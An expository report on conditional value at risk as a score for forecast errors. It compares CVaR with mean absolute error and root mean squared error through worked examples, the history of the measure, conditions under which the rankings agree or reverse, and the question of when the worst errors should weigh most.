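# Scoring forecasts by their worst errors: conditional value at risk, mean absolute error and the choice between them

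## Forecast errors and three ways to summarise them

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes in a set, such as the worst tenth or the worst twentieth. Mathematicians proposed it around 2000 as a measure of how much an investment loses when things go badly. It can also summarise a forecaster's errors. The CVaR of those errors at the 90% level is the average size of the largest tenth.

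Most fields compare forecasters by an average over the whole record. Macroeconomists typically use root mean squared error, mean absolute error and log scores, and run statistical tests to check whether a difference in average performance is real, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026). But a small average loss can coexist with large losses on rare groups of cases, as Mansouri (2026) points out in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*. *Overlay_dx* (2026), a paper on automating forecast evaluation, notes that mean absolute error, being an average, does not pick out the very large errors. Judging whether averaging only the worst errors is a good remedy is harder, and first requires exact definitions.

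### Errors and their averages

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or next quarter's inflation. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 8, the error is −2. Many practitioners subtract the other way round, so that a forecast that is too high has a positive error. The textbook chapter *Error measures* favours that version, but its main advice is that people discussing errors agree on one. The choice doesn't affect the measures below, because they all use the absolute error, which is the size of the error without its sign.

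A loss is the number charged for one forecast once the outcome is known. The absolute error is one possible loss and the squared error is another; for both, lower is better. A record of $n$ forecasts with errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ then has two standard summaries, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}.$$

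The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are both in the same units as the quantity being forecast, but the RMSE gives more weight to large errors. A single error of 10 adds as much to the MAE as ten errors of 1, but it adds as much to the sum of squares used in the RMSE as a hundred errors of 1.

*Error measures* gives a small example of what this does. Demand for a product alternates between 10 and 12 over ten months. One forecast is a flat 11, which is always off by 1. Another follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low, so it has both the lower MAE and the lower mean squared error. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the MAEs become 1.8 for the flat forecast and 1.5 for the zigzag, which is still ahead. The mean squared errors rise from 1 and 0.25 to 9 and 11.25, so one month that neither forecast came near puts the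 flat forecast ahead. The chapter describes this sensitivity as good if the outliers are meaningful and as a distraction if they are not.

Researchers have tended to prefer squared error. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, searched the 2008 volumes of leading journals for papers that summarise forecasts by a mean score. Of the 63 such papers in *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error, with some using both. Of the 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used squared error and 10 used absolute error. Businesses tended to prefer absolute error. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 9% of respondents used squared error, 36% absolute error and 44% absolute error as a percentage of the outcome. All of these losses were averaged over all the cases.

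Three invented forecasters, each with a record of 20 forecasts, illustrate the differences. A misses by 1 nineteen times and by 15 once. B misses by 2 every time, and C by 4 every time. A's absolute errors add up to 19 + 15 = 34, so A's MAE is 34/20 = 1.7. A's squared errors add up to 19 + 225 = 244; dividing by 20 gives 12.2, and the square root of that is an RMSE of 3.49. B's and C's errors never vary in size, so MAE and RMSE are both 2 for B and both 4 for C. A therefore has the best MAE of the three, but B has the best RMSE.

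### The worst share of the errors

CVaR is defined using quantiles. The α-quantile of a set of losses is the smallest number with at least a share α of the losses at or below it. The 50% quantile is the median. In finance, a high quantile of losses, such as the 90% or 99% quantile, is called value at risk (VaR).

VaR can also be applied to forecast errors, for instance by taking the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. This is useful when forecasts can be accurate overall but miss badly at the peaks. Efkarpidis, Kothona and Christoforidis (2026), in *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction*, compared 13 methods of predicting the demand for heating and hot water in Scottish homes, and even the method they judged most accurate underestimated the high spikes in demand.

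A quantile marks where the tail starts but not how far it extends. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) object in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is the *smallest* loss among the worst cases, which is a strange thing to measure when the worst cases are the worry. Nineteen of forecaster A's 20 misses are 1, so A's VaR at 90% is 1. It would still be 1 if the single large miss were 15,000. Acerbi and Tasche proposed using the average loss in the worst cases instead, which is CVaR.

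The recipe for a finite record goes like this.

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
2. Choose a tail level α, say 90%. The tail share is 1 − α, here 10%, and the number of cases that count is $k = n(1-\alpha)$.
3. Average the $k$ largest losses. If $k$ is not a whole number, the next loss in line counts for the fraction left over.

For 20 forecasts at the 90% level, $k$ is 2. A's two largest misses are 15 and 1, so its CVaR is their average, 8. B's CVaR is 2 and C's is 4.

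| Forecaster | MAE | RMSE | VaR at 90% | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 nineteen times, 15 once) | 1.7 | 3.49 | 1 | 8 |
| B (always 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C (always 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

MAE ranks the forecasters A, B, C from best to worst; RMSE ranks them B, A, C; and CVaR ranks them B, C, A. Forecaster A has the smallest average error but ranks last by CVaR, behind C, whose errors are all at least 4.

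The number of misses in the tail, $k$, is not always a whole number. At α = 93%, the tail share is 7% and $k$ = 20 × 0.07 = 1.4. A's large miss counts in full and the next miss counts for 0.4, which gives (15 + 0.4 × 1)/1.4 = 15.4/1.4 = 11. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) works through a similar case with six equally likely losses at α = 7/12. The tail contains two and a half losses, so the two largest get a weight of 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5.

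The obvious shortcuts fail badly on short records. One is to average every loss at least as large as the VaR. For A at 90% the VaR is 1, so all 20 misses qualify and the result is 1.7, the same as the MAE. Another is to average only the losses strictly above the VaR, which gives 15. The correct value is 8, because the large miss of 15 fills half of the 10% tail and ordinary misses of 1 fill the other half. Sarykalin and colleagues note that both shortcuts can jump when the level α moves slightly, whereas CVaR changes continuously. Rounding $k$ down to a whole number does no harm when the tail holds thousands of cases, but for A at 93% it would raise the result from 11 to 15.

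As a formula, with $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the record (or the expected value, if $L$ follows a probability distribution), CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; L-\text{VaR}_\alpha)\big].$$

In words: start at the threshold, take the average overshoot beyond it, and scale that overshoot up, because it falls on only a share 1 − α of the cases. Forecaster A shows the formula at work. At every level up to 95%, A's VaR is 1. Only the miss of 15 overshoots, by 14, and spread over 20 forecasts that is an average overshoot of 0.7. Hence

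$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = 1 + \frac{0.7}{1-\alpha} \quad \text{for } \alpha \le 95\%.$$

This gives 1 + 7 = 8 at 90% and 1 + 10 = 11 at 93%, as before. At α = 0 it gives 1.7, which is the MAE. At α = 95% it gives 1 + 14 = 15, which is the largest error, and CVaR stays at 15 at any higher level because the tail then covers at most one forecast.

For any record, CVaR at α = 0 is the mean of all the losses, so the CVaR of absolute errors is the MAE. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the largest loss. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of risk measures, states both limits for probability distributions in general and warns that the upper one can be infinite, as it is for a normal distribution, which has no largest possible value. Choosing α therefore sets how far the score moves from average performance towards the worst case. The RMSE does not correspond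 to any fixed α, because it counts every error and gives larger errors more weight.

Royset also lists several equivalent formulas. One describes CVaR as the average of all the VaRs from level α upwards,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du,$$

and another writes it as the minimum of a simple expression, which is what makes it convenient to optimise. His survey has a good illustration of why the choice between VaR and CVaR matters, too. Two decisions lead to uncertain losses with the same mean and the same standard deviation. At the 80% level the VaRs are 0.106 and 0.122, a slight advantage for the first decision. The CVaRs are 0.404 and 0.230, a large advantage for the second, because the first decision's losses can run much higher once they pass the threshold.

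### Where CVaR came from, and its other names

By the late 1990s, VaR was the standard risk measure of banks and their regulators. In papers of 1997 and 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out axioms for a "coherent" measure of risk. One axiom is that the risk of two portfolios held together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR satisfies this axiom, but VaR can violate it, so spreading money over more investments can appear to increase risk when measured by VaR.

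Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the term "conditional value-at-risk" in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000), where they showed how to find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR and obtain its VaR at the same time. They named 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels in common use and expected the method to be useful outside finance. For simplicity, they assumed that the distribution of losses has no jumps, but the distribution of errors in a record of 20 forecasts consists entirely of jumps. The fractional counting above comes from the more general definition they developed in a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Royset mentions that statisticians had long worked with one ingredient of CVaR, integrals of quantiles, which also underlie the Lorenz curve, the usual graph of income inequality.

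Acerbi and Tasche arrived at the same quantity but called it "expected shortfall", which they thought better described an average over the worst cases. In a second paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), they proved that expected shortfall equals CVaR. Royset prefers "superquantile", which has no financial connotations. The quantity is also called mean excess loss, mean shortfall, average value at risk and tail value at risk.

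Some authors use "tail conditional expectation", and occasionally one of the names above, for the average of all values at or beyond the VaR. That is the shortcut that gives forecaster A 1.7 instead of 8. The meaning of α also varies. Here it is the level, such as 90%, but Acerbi and Tasche use it for the tail share, such as 10%. They also count profits rather than losses, so their worst cases are the lowest numbers. An "expected shortfall at 10%" in one paper and a "CVaR at 90%" in another are usually the same calculation.

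### The CVaR of errors and forecasts of CVaR

CVaR can be used to score forecasts, or it can be the quantity being forecast. A bank that wants to know how much its portfolio stands to lose if tomorrow is a bad day may forecast the portfolio's VaR or CVaR, and the accuracy of that forecast must then be measured in some other way. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025), for example, forecasts the VaR of an equities trading desk and checks the models by counting breaches, the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. It then uses the MAE and RMSE to identify models that avoid breaches only by making the bank hold too much capital in reserve.

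Gneiting, too, discusses CVaR as a quantity that a forecaster states. He shows that it is not "elicitable", meaning that no scoring function makes the true CVaR the uniquely best answer on average. That result concerns forecasts of CVaR. It does not by itself rule out computing the CVaR of a forecaster's errors on temperature or inflation, which is the use this report considers.

*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025), for example, compared 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from past forecasting competitions and tourism data. It calculated each method's average percentage error on each series, then ranked the methods by the mean over all series and, separately, by the mean over the tenth of the series on which each method did worst. NHITS, a neural network, came first in both rankings, but the order below it changed a good deal. An automatic version of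 exponential smoothing, a classical method that weights recent observations most, was second on average but did poorly on its worst tenth. LightGBM, which builds its forecasts from decision trees, ranked poorly on average and second on the worst tenth.

Two details of the calculation affect how to read that ranking. First, each series' loss is already an average over 4 quarterly or 12 monthly forecasts, so a single disastrous month may be diluted before the tail score is calculated. Second, each method is scored on its own worst tenth of the series, so two methods' scores can rest on different series, as with any CVaR of errors. CVaR therefore measures how badly a method does on its own worst series, which is different from how it does on series that are hard to forecast. Cerqueira and colleagues also compared the methods on a fixed set of hard cases, the tenth of the series on which a naive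 baseline (repeating the value from the same season a year before) did worst. Simple exponential smoothing did best on average on that set.

### Losses for probability forecasts

Many forecasts are probability forecasts, which give either the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain, or a distribution over the values a quantity might take. These forecasts need their own losses, and this section defines four common ones.

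The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is a penalty of about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01.

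The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores forecasts of a quantile, such as the level that electricity demand should stay below nine times in ten. For a forecast $x$ of the $q$-quantile and an outcome $y$, the loss is $q(y-x)$ if the outcome is higher than the forecast and $(1-q)(x-y)$ if it is lower. With $q = 0.9$ and a forecast of 100, an outcome of 110 gives a loss of 9 and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of 1. With $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

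The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for a full distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integrand is a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$", and the integral adds these up over every threshold. When the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, as *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) notes, so averaging it over such forecasts gives back the MAE.

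Forecasters get the best expected value on the plain average of these scores by reporting what they believe. But each score gives one loss per forecast, so it is also possible to sort the losses and average only the worst share. *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) does this with the quantile losses of electricity-demand forecasts, and trains its model on a weighted sum of the average loss and the CVaR.

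How large the CVaR can get depends on the loss function. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is at most 1, even when the forecaster was certain and wrong, so its CVaR is also at most 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a single forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens makes the loss infinite, along with the average and the CVaR at every level.

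## When the three measures rank forecasters differently

Forecaster A, who misses by 1 on nineteen forecasts and by 15 on one, has the best MAE of the three invented forecasters and the worst CVaR at the 90% level. Two other ways of writing CVaR show how large such a disagreement can get and when it can't happen.

### Two other ways of writing CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR is the lowest value a simple expression can take as a threshold $c$ varies:

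$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{c}\left\{c+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;L-c)\big]\right\}.$$

The earlier formula for CVaR is this expression with $c$ set at the VaR, so the theorem is that no other threshold gives a lower value. Raising $c$ slightly increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times the share of losses above $c$, divided by 1 − α. Raising $c$ therefore lowers the expression as long as more than a share 1 − α of the losses lie above it, which is true until $c$ reaches the VaR. For forecaster A at the 90% level, the expression equals 17 at $c=0$, 8 at $c=1$, 10 at $c=5$ and 15 at $c=15$. The minimum is 8, at A's VaR of 1.

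With this formula, anyone choosing a portfolio or a forecasting model can optimise the choice and the threshold $c$ together. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that if the loss is a convex function of the choice and the permitted choices form a convex set, the joint problem is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Minimising VaR directly has no such guarantee. Researchers who train models on tail losses generally start from this formula.

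The second way of writing CVaR involves reweighting the record. Imagine a hostile critic who may change how much each forecast counts. The critic multiplies the weight of case $i$ by a factor $q_i$, under two rules: the factors must average 1, and none may exceed 1/(1 − α). CVaR is the worst average the critic can produce:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_iL_i,\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha},\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1.$$

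At the 90% level, the critic can multiply a miss's weight by at most 10. For A, the critic applies that factor to the miss of 15, which raises its weight from a twentieth of the record to half, and the average is again 8. Royset gives this form of CVaR for any loss with finitely many possible values. He also points out that it makes CVaR suitable for someone who cares only about the average but distrusts the probabilities.

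### What a published MAE or RMSE implies about the tail

A paper that reports only an MAE or an RMSE still puts limits on the CVaR of the absolute errors:

$$\text{MAE}\;\le\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\text{MAE}}{1-\alpha},\qquad\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}.$$

The lower limit holds because the critic can always leave every factor at 1, which gives the MAE. The first upper limit holds because setting $c=0$ in the minimisation formula gives MAE/(1 − α), and the minimum can't be higher than that. For the second, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the squared CVaR is at most the average squared error within the tail. That average is at most RMSE²/(1 − α), its value when the tail contains all of the squared error in the record.

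| Level | CVaR is at most this many times the MAE | and at most this many times the RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3.16 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.47 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |

These limits are wide. Given A's MAE of 1.7, its CVaR at 90% could be anywhere from 1.7 to 17. Its RMSE of 3.49 lowers the upper limit to 11.0, and the true value is 8. A forecaster's CVaR equals the upper limit set by MAE when its forecasts are exactly right outside the tail. It equals the lower limit when the forecaster misses by the same amount every time, as B and C do.

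A reader who has both numbers can do a little better, because RMSE² − MAE² is the variance of the absolute errors. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the reweighting form gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\text{MAE}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2-\text{MAE}^2}.$$

At 90% the first square root is 3. The ceiling for A is now 1.7 + 3 × 3.05 = 10.9, a small improvement. B's MAE and RMSE are both 2, so its ceiling is also 2, which is exact.

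The limits are nearly useless for comparing forecasters. MAEs alone can show that one forecaster has the lower CVaR at 90% only if its MAE is less than a tenth of the other's, and rival methods seldom differ that much. Finding out which forecaster has the worse tail requires the individual errors, or a reason to believe that the two error distributions have similar shapes.

### When the rankings must agree

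If one forecaster's errors are distributed exactly like another's, except that they are all 1.2 times as large, then the MAE, the RMSE and the CVaR at every level are also 1.2 times as large, so all three measures rank the two forecasters the same way. The best-known case is normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, whose distributions differ only in scale. If their standard deviation is σ, the MAE is 0.80σ, the RMSE is σ and the CVaR of the absolute errors at 90% is 2.06σ, or about 2.6 times the MAE. Similarly, Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if investment losses are normally distributed and the requirement for a minimum expected return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest VaR and the lowest CVaR.

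Bias alone can make the measures disagree, even when errors are normal. Diebold and Shin (2016), in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance*, compared a forecaster whose errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with rivals whose errors have other means and standard deviations. They computed numerically which combinations make MAE and mean squared error rank the two forecasters differently, and found that these combinations form a small region, but one too big to ignore. In an extreme case, a rival who is always 0.9 too low loses on MAE (0.9 against 0.80) but wins on RMSE (0.9 against 1) and on CVaR at 90% (0.9 against 2.06). Diebold and Shin conjecture that disagreements are more pronounced when errors are asymmetric or have fat tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

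One forecaster can also be the clear winner when the two have errors of different shapes. If one forecaster's CVaR is at least as low as the other's at every α, then that forecaster's average loss is at least as low under every loss that rises with the size of the miss at a constant or increasing rate. This relation is the increasing convex order. Absolute error and squared error are both losses of this kind, so MAE and RMSE must agree with CVaR. An equivalent test is to check that one forecaster's average overshoot, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, L-c)]$, is never higher than the other's at any threshold $c$. Passing this test implies the CVaR condition because, if the expression inside the braces of the minimisation formula is no higher at every $c$, its minimum is no higher either.

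Jin, Corradi and Swanson (2016), in *Robust Forecast Comparison*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They keep the sign of the errors and ask whether one forecaster is better under every convex loss that is zero for a perfect forecast, including losses that are larger for forecasts that are too low than for those that are too high. The condition compares average overshoots separately on each side of zero, and they link it to second-order stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare risky prospects. A stricter condition, linked to first-order dominance, also covers non-convex losses. They applied the test to exchange rates for six industrialised countries. Corradi, Jin and Swanson (2023), in *Robust forecast superiority testing*, replaced the original tests, which had the stated error rate only in the least favourable case, and assessed pools of expert forecasters.

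As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, conditions like these give only a partial ordering, and many pairs of forecasters have no winner. Two quick checks can rule a forecaster out. At the highest levels CVaR is the largest miss, so a forecaster with a larger worst miss than its rival can't be ahead at every level. Neither can a forecaster with the higher MAE, because MAE is the CVaR at α = 0. Neither A nor B passes both checks, so neither is ahead at every level.

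Right-or-wrong forecasts, such as predictions of who will win an election, never produce a reversal. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the error rate is $p$, then the MAE is $p$, the RMSE is $\sqrt{p}$, and

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\;\frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

Mansouri works out the case where the error rate is below the tail share. At the 90% level, where the tail is the worst 10% of forecasts, error rates of 3% and 8% give CVaRs of 0.3 and 0.8. Once the error rate reaches the tail share, every forecast in the tail is wrong and the CVaR is 1, so forecasters who are wrong 10% and 40% of the time tie. CVaR can therefore hide differences in error rate here, but it can't reverse the ranking by error rate.

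### Where the rankings cross

For other losses, a simple identity shows what a reversal requires. The MAE is a weighted average of the tail and everything else:

$$\text{MAE}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{CVaR}_\alpha+\alpha\times(\text{average of the remaining errors}).$$

With errors split at the 90% level, A's MAE is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 and B's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. A's average error is 6 higher than B's in the tail, which adds 0.6 to A's MAE relative to B's, and 1 lower elsewhere, which subtracts 0.9. A forecaster can therefore have a lower MAE and a higher CVaR whenever a small advantage on most cases outweighs a large disadvantage on a few.

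The CVaR ranking depends on the level α, so a claim that A is the worst forecaster by CVaR is incomplete without the level. A's CVaR is 1 + 0.7/(1 − α), while B's and C's stay at 2 and 4. A therefore ranks first at levels below 30%, second between 30% and about 77%, and last above that. At 50%, the CVaR ranking is B, A, C, the same as the RMSE ranking.

*Tales from tails* (Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos, 2019) gives a real example using 100 series drawn at random from the M3 Competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. One method had an average percentage error of 12.27% and the other 12.42%, but their largest errors were 80.64% and 46.28% respectively. With 100 series, the largest error is also the CVaR at the 99% level, so the identity applies. On its other 99 series, the first method averaged about 11.6% and the second about 12.1%. That half-point advantage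 gave the first method the lower overall average despite its larger worst error. One error out of 100 is weak evidence that the first method is more prone to extreme errors, but the example shows that a small advantage on the other series can hide a much larger worst error in the average.

Spiliotis and colleagues propose scoring methods by combining the median error with the spread of the errors, rather than by the tail alone. They object that a high percentile of the errors depends on an arbitrary choice of level and ignores a method's typical accuracy. Both objections also apply to CVaR.

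RMSE and CVaR can also disagree, and RMSE is sometimes more sensitive to a single disastrous error. Suppose two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts. The first is perfect except for one miss of 100, and the second is perfect except for 100 misses of 2. Their RMSEs are 3.16 and 0.63, so the first ranks much worse. Their CVaRs at 90% are 1 and 2, which reverses the ranking, because CVaR at this level averages the worst 100 errors and the first forecaster's one large miss is averaged with 99 zeros. At 99%, CVaR averages only the worst ten errors, giving 10 and 2, and the ranking agrees with RMSE.

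### The best forecast changes too

The choice of measure also affects which forecast a forecaster should give. Each measure of error has its own "statistic", the constant closest to the uncertain quantity by that measure (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026, *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*). This statistic is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error.

Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. A forecast of $x$, between 0 and 10, misses by $x$ with probability 0.9 and by $10-x$ with probability 0.1. The MAE is therefore $0.9x + 0.1(10-x) = 1 + 0.8x$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The RMSE is lowest at the mean, $x = 1$. The CVaR at 90% is the larger of the two misses, so it is lowest where they are equal, at $x = 5$.

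| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The forecast of 5 halves the CVaR, but it raises the MAE from 1 to 5 and is never close to the outcome. The best forecast here is 0 at every CVaR level below 80% and 5 at every level above it.

In the minimisation formula for the absolute error of a forecast $x$, $x-c$ and $x+c$ can be treated as the lower and upper ends of a band. An error exceeds $c$ only when the outcome falls outside the band, so each end can be chosen separately. The best band leaves half the tail share above it and half below it. At the 90% level, its ends are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcome, and the best forecast is the midpoint between them. Grechuk and colleagues report a closely related finding that support vector regression, a method that ignores errors below a chosen size, estimates the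 average of two symmetric quantiles. In the 0-or-10 example, the best forecast jumps at the 80% level because the upper quantile is 10 only if half the tail share is less than 10%, which happens above that level.

For a symmetric distribution, the midpoint, median and mean coincide, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the forecast. For the skewed distributions in between, the choice matters, but less than in the 0-or-10 case. An exponential distribution with mean 1, often used for waiting times, has a median of 0.69, and the midpoint of its 5% and 95% quantiles is 1.52. Forecasting 1.52 instead of 0.69 lowers the CVaR at 90% from 2.61 to 1.99 and raises the MAE from 0.69 to 0.96.

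A ranking can therefore reflect what forecasters were aiming at rather than how much they knew. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knew how the data arose and forecast the true mean each day had an average squared error of 5.07, while a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day had 7.61. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who gave the median instead would have scored 0.86. The pessimist, who knew nothing about how the data arose, beat the statistician on absolute error only because 0.05 happened to be a better guess at the median than the mean was.

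### The dispute over MAE and RMSE

Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two averages to use. Diebold and Shin prefer MAE. They plot the share of a forecaster's errors at or below each value. For a perfect forecaster, this curve jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and they propose judging others by the area between each forecaster's curve and the perfect curve. This area equals the expected absolute error. The expected squared error equals the same area with each strip weighted by twice its distance from zero. Diebold and Shin see no obvious reason to want that weighting, apart from mathematical convenience.

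There is a reason, though, if the user needs the mean. Over 100 days of the 0-or-10 quantity, the expected total is 100. Daily forecasts of 1 add up to 100, while the forecasts of 0 that minimise MAE add up to 0. The statistical case for either measure depends on how the errors are distributed. Maximum likelihood amounts to minimising squared error when errors are normal, and absolute error when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Gneiting recommends deciding whether you want a mean or a median, telling the forecasters, and using a score that matches.

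MAE and RMSE together don't determine how bad a forecaster's worst errors are. Suppose that forecaster D misses by 2 nine times in ten and by 12 the rest of the time, while forecaster E is exactly right half the time and misses by 6 the other half. Both have an MAE of 3 and an RMSE of 4.24, so a paper that reported only these two standard measures would not distinguish them. At the 90% level, however, D's CVaR is 12 and E's is 6. Below the 75% level the order reverses, because E's misses of 6 are more frequent than D's misses of 12.

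In Diebold and Shin's picture, MAE counts every strip of the area equally, and squared error gives more weight to strips farther from zero. CVaR ignores the strips closer to zero than the VaR, scales up the area of those beyond it, and adds the VaR itself. Someone who prefers RMSE because it "punishes large errors" is therefore choosing one particular weighting, which has no tail level and may not match anyone's idea of which errors are ruinous.

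### Pooled and per-case CVaR

Each CVaR above is the average of the worst share of losses pooled from all cases. Some studies instead calculate a CVaR for each case, from the range of possible losses in that case, and average the results. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose a weather forecaster faces 18 calm days and 2 stormy ones, and always misses by 1 on calm days and by 10 on stormy days. Each day's loss is certain, so each day's CVaR equals that day's loss. The average of these CVaRs is (18 + 20)/20 = 1.9, the same as the MAE, while the pooled CVaR at 90% is 10. A second forecaster has, on any day, a 90% chance of being exactly right and a 10% chance of missing by 8. Each day's CVaR at 90% is then 8, and so is the pooled CVaR. The first forecaster does better on the average of per-case CVaRs (1.9 against 8), but the second does better on the pooled CVaR (8 against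 10).

The pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the per-case CVaRs at the same level, because pooling requires a single threshold $c$ for all the cases, while the per-case calculation can choose the best threshold for each. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that, unlike minimising an average loss, minimising the pooled CVaR therefore doesn't split into a separate problem for each case. It splits only once the threshold is fixed, and the threshold depends on all the cases together.

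For example, the best forecast for the 0-or-10 quantity on its own, at the 90% level, is 5. If it is one case among many and the shared threshold is 3, the best forecast is 3. If the other cases are harder and the shared threshold is 6, any forecast from 4 to 6 keeps both possible misses within the threshold, so all of these forecasts give the same pooled CVaR. Under pooled CVaR, the best forecast for one quantity therefore depends on how hard the unrelated quantities in the same record are to forecast, which is never true of MAE or RMSE.

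A record of past forecasts usually contains only one outcome per case, so the per-case CVaR equals the loss in that case, and averaging these values gives the MAE. To get a different result, an analyst needs a distribution of possible losses for each case, either from a model or from repeated runs of the same forecast. If the distribution comes from a model, the per-case CVaR also reflects the model's mistakes about how likely bad outcomes are, whereas the pooled CVaR of a record uses only errors that occurred.

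## Whether a decision maker should weigh the worst errors most

If forecaster A has a lower MAE than B but B has a lower CVaR, someone choosing between them needs a reason to care more about one measure than the other. There are four common arguments for giving the largest errors more weight: harm can grow faster than the error, a large enough error can ruin whoever relied on the forecast, some decisions happen only once, and hard cases may become more common. Only the last argument supports using CVaR in particular, rather than another measure that emphasizes large errors.

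### Harm, ruin and one-off decisions

A power company that is 50 megawatts short can buy from a neighbour, but one that is 1,000 megawatts short may have to cut customers off. When harm grows faster than the error, as it does here, the MAE gives large misses too little weight. How much more weight they should get depends on how fast the harm grows. If harm is the square of the error, the average harm is 12.2 for A, 4 for B and 16 for C, who always misses by 4, so A is a better choice than C. If harm is the cube of the error, the averages are 170, 8 and 64, and C is better than A. CVaR at 90% ranks A last either way. A decision maker who knows how the harm grows can average the harm directly, without choosing a tail level.

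Diebold and Shin prove a general version of this point. Any loss that rises with the size of the miss weights errors, and the weight at each size is the slope of the loss there. Choosing a loss therefore means deciding how much harm one more unit of error does when the error is already 1, 10 or 100. CVaR gives every extra unit in the tail the same weight, so it can't reflect harm that keeps accelerating as errors grow. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, construct loss distributions in which a rare loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks, yet the CVaR stays the same. In a simpler version, one forecaster misses by 100 in 1% of cases and another misses by 1,000 in 0.1% of cases. If both are otherwise exact, both have a CVaR of 10 at the 90% level.

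Ruin is an extreme case of accelerating harm. Suppose a firm goes bankrupt if a forecast misses by more than 9. Forecaster F misses by 8 one time in ten, G misses by 10 one time in twenty, and both are otherwise exact. At the 90% level, F's CVaR is 8 and G's is 5, but only G can bankrupt the firm. The firm needs to know how often each forecaster misses by more than 9, which is never for F and 5% of the time for G. If the firm relies on G for twenty independent forecasts, it has a 64% chance of bankruptcy.

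CVaR does limit the probability of ruin. If the CVaR is below a ruinous threshold $T$, the share of misses above $T$ is at most (1 − α) × CVaR/$T$, because a larger share would make the tail average higher. This limit is 5.6% for G, close to the true share of 5%, but 8.9% for F, whose true share is zero. A low CVaR therefore gives some reassurance about ruin, but the forecaster with the lower CVaR isn't necessarily the safer one.

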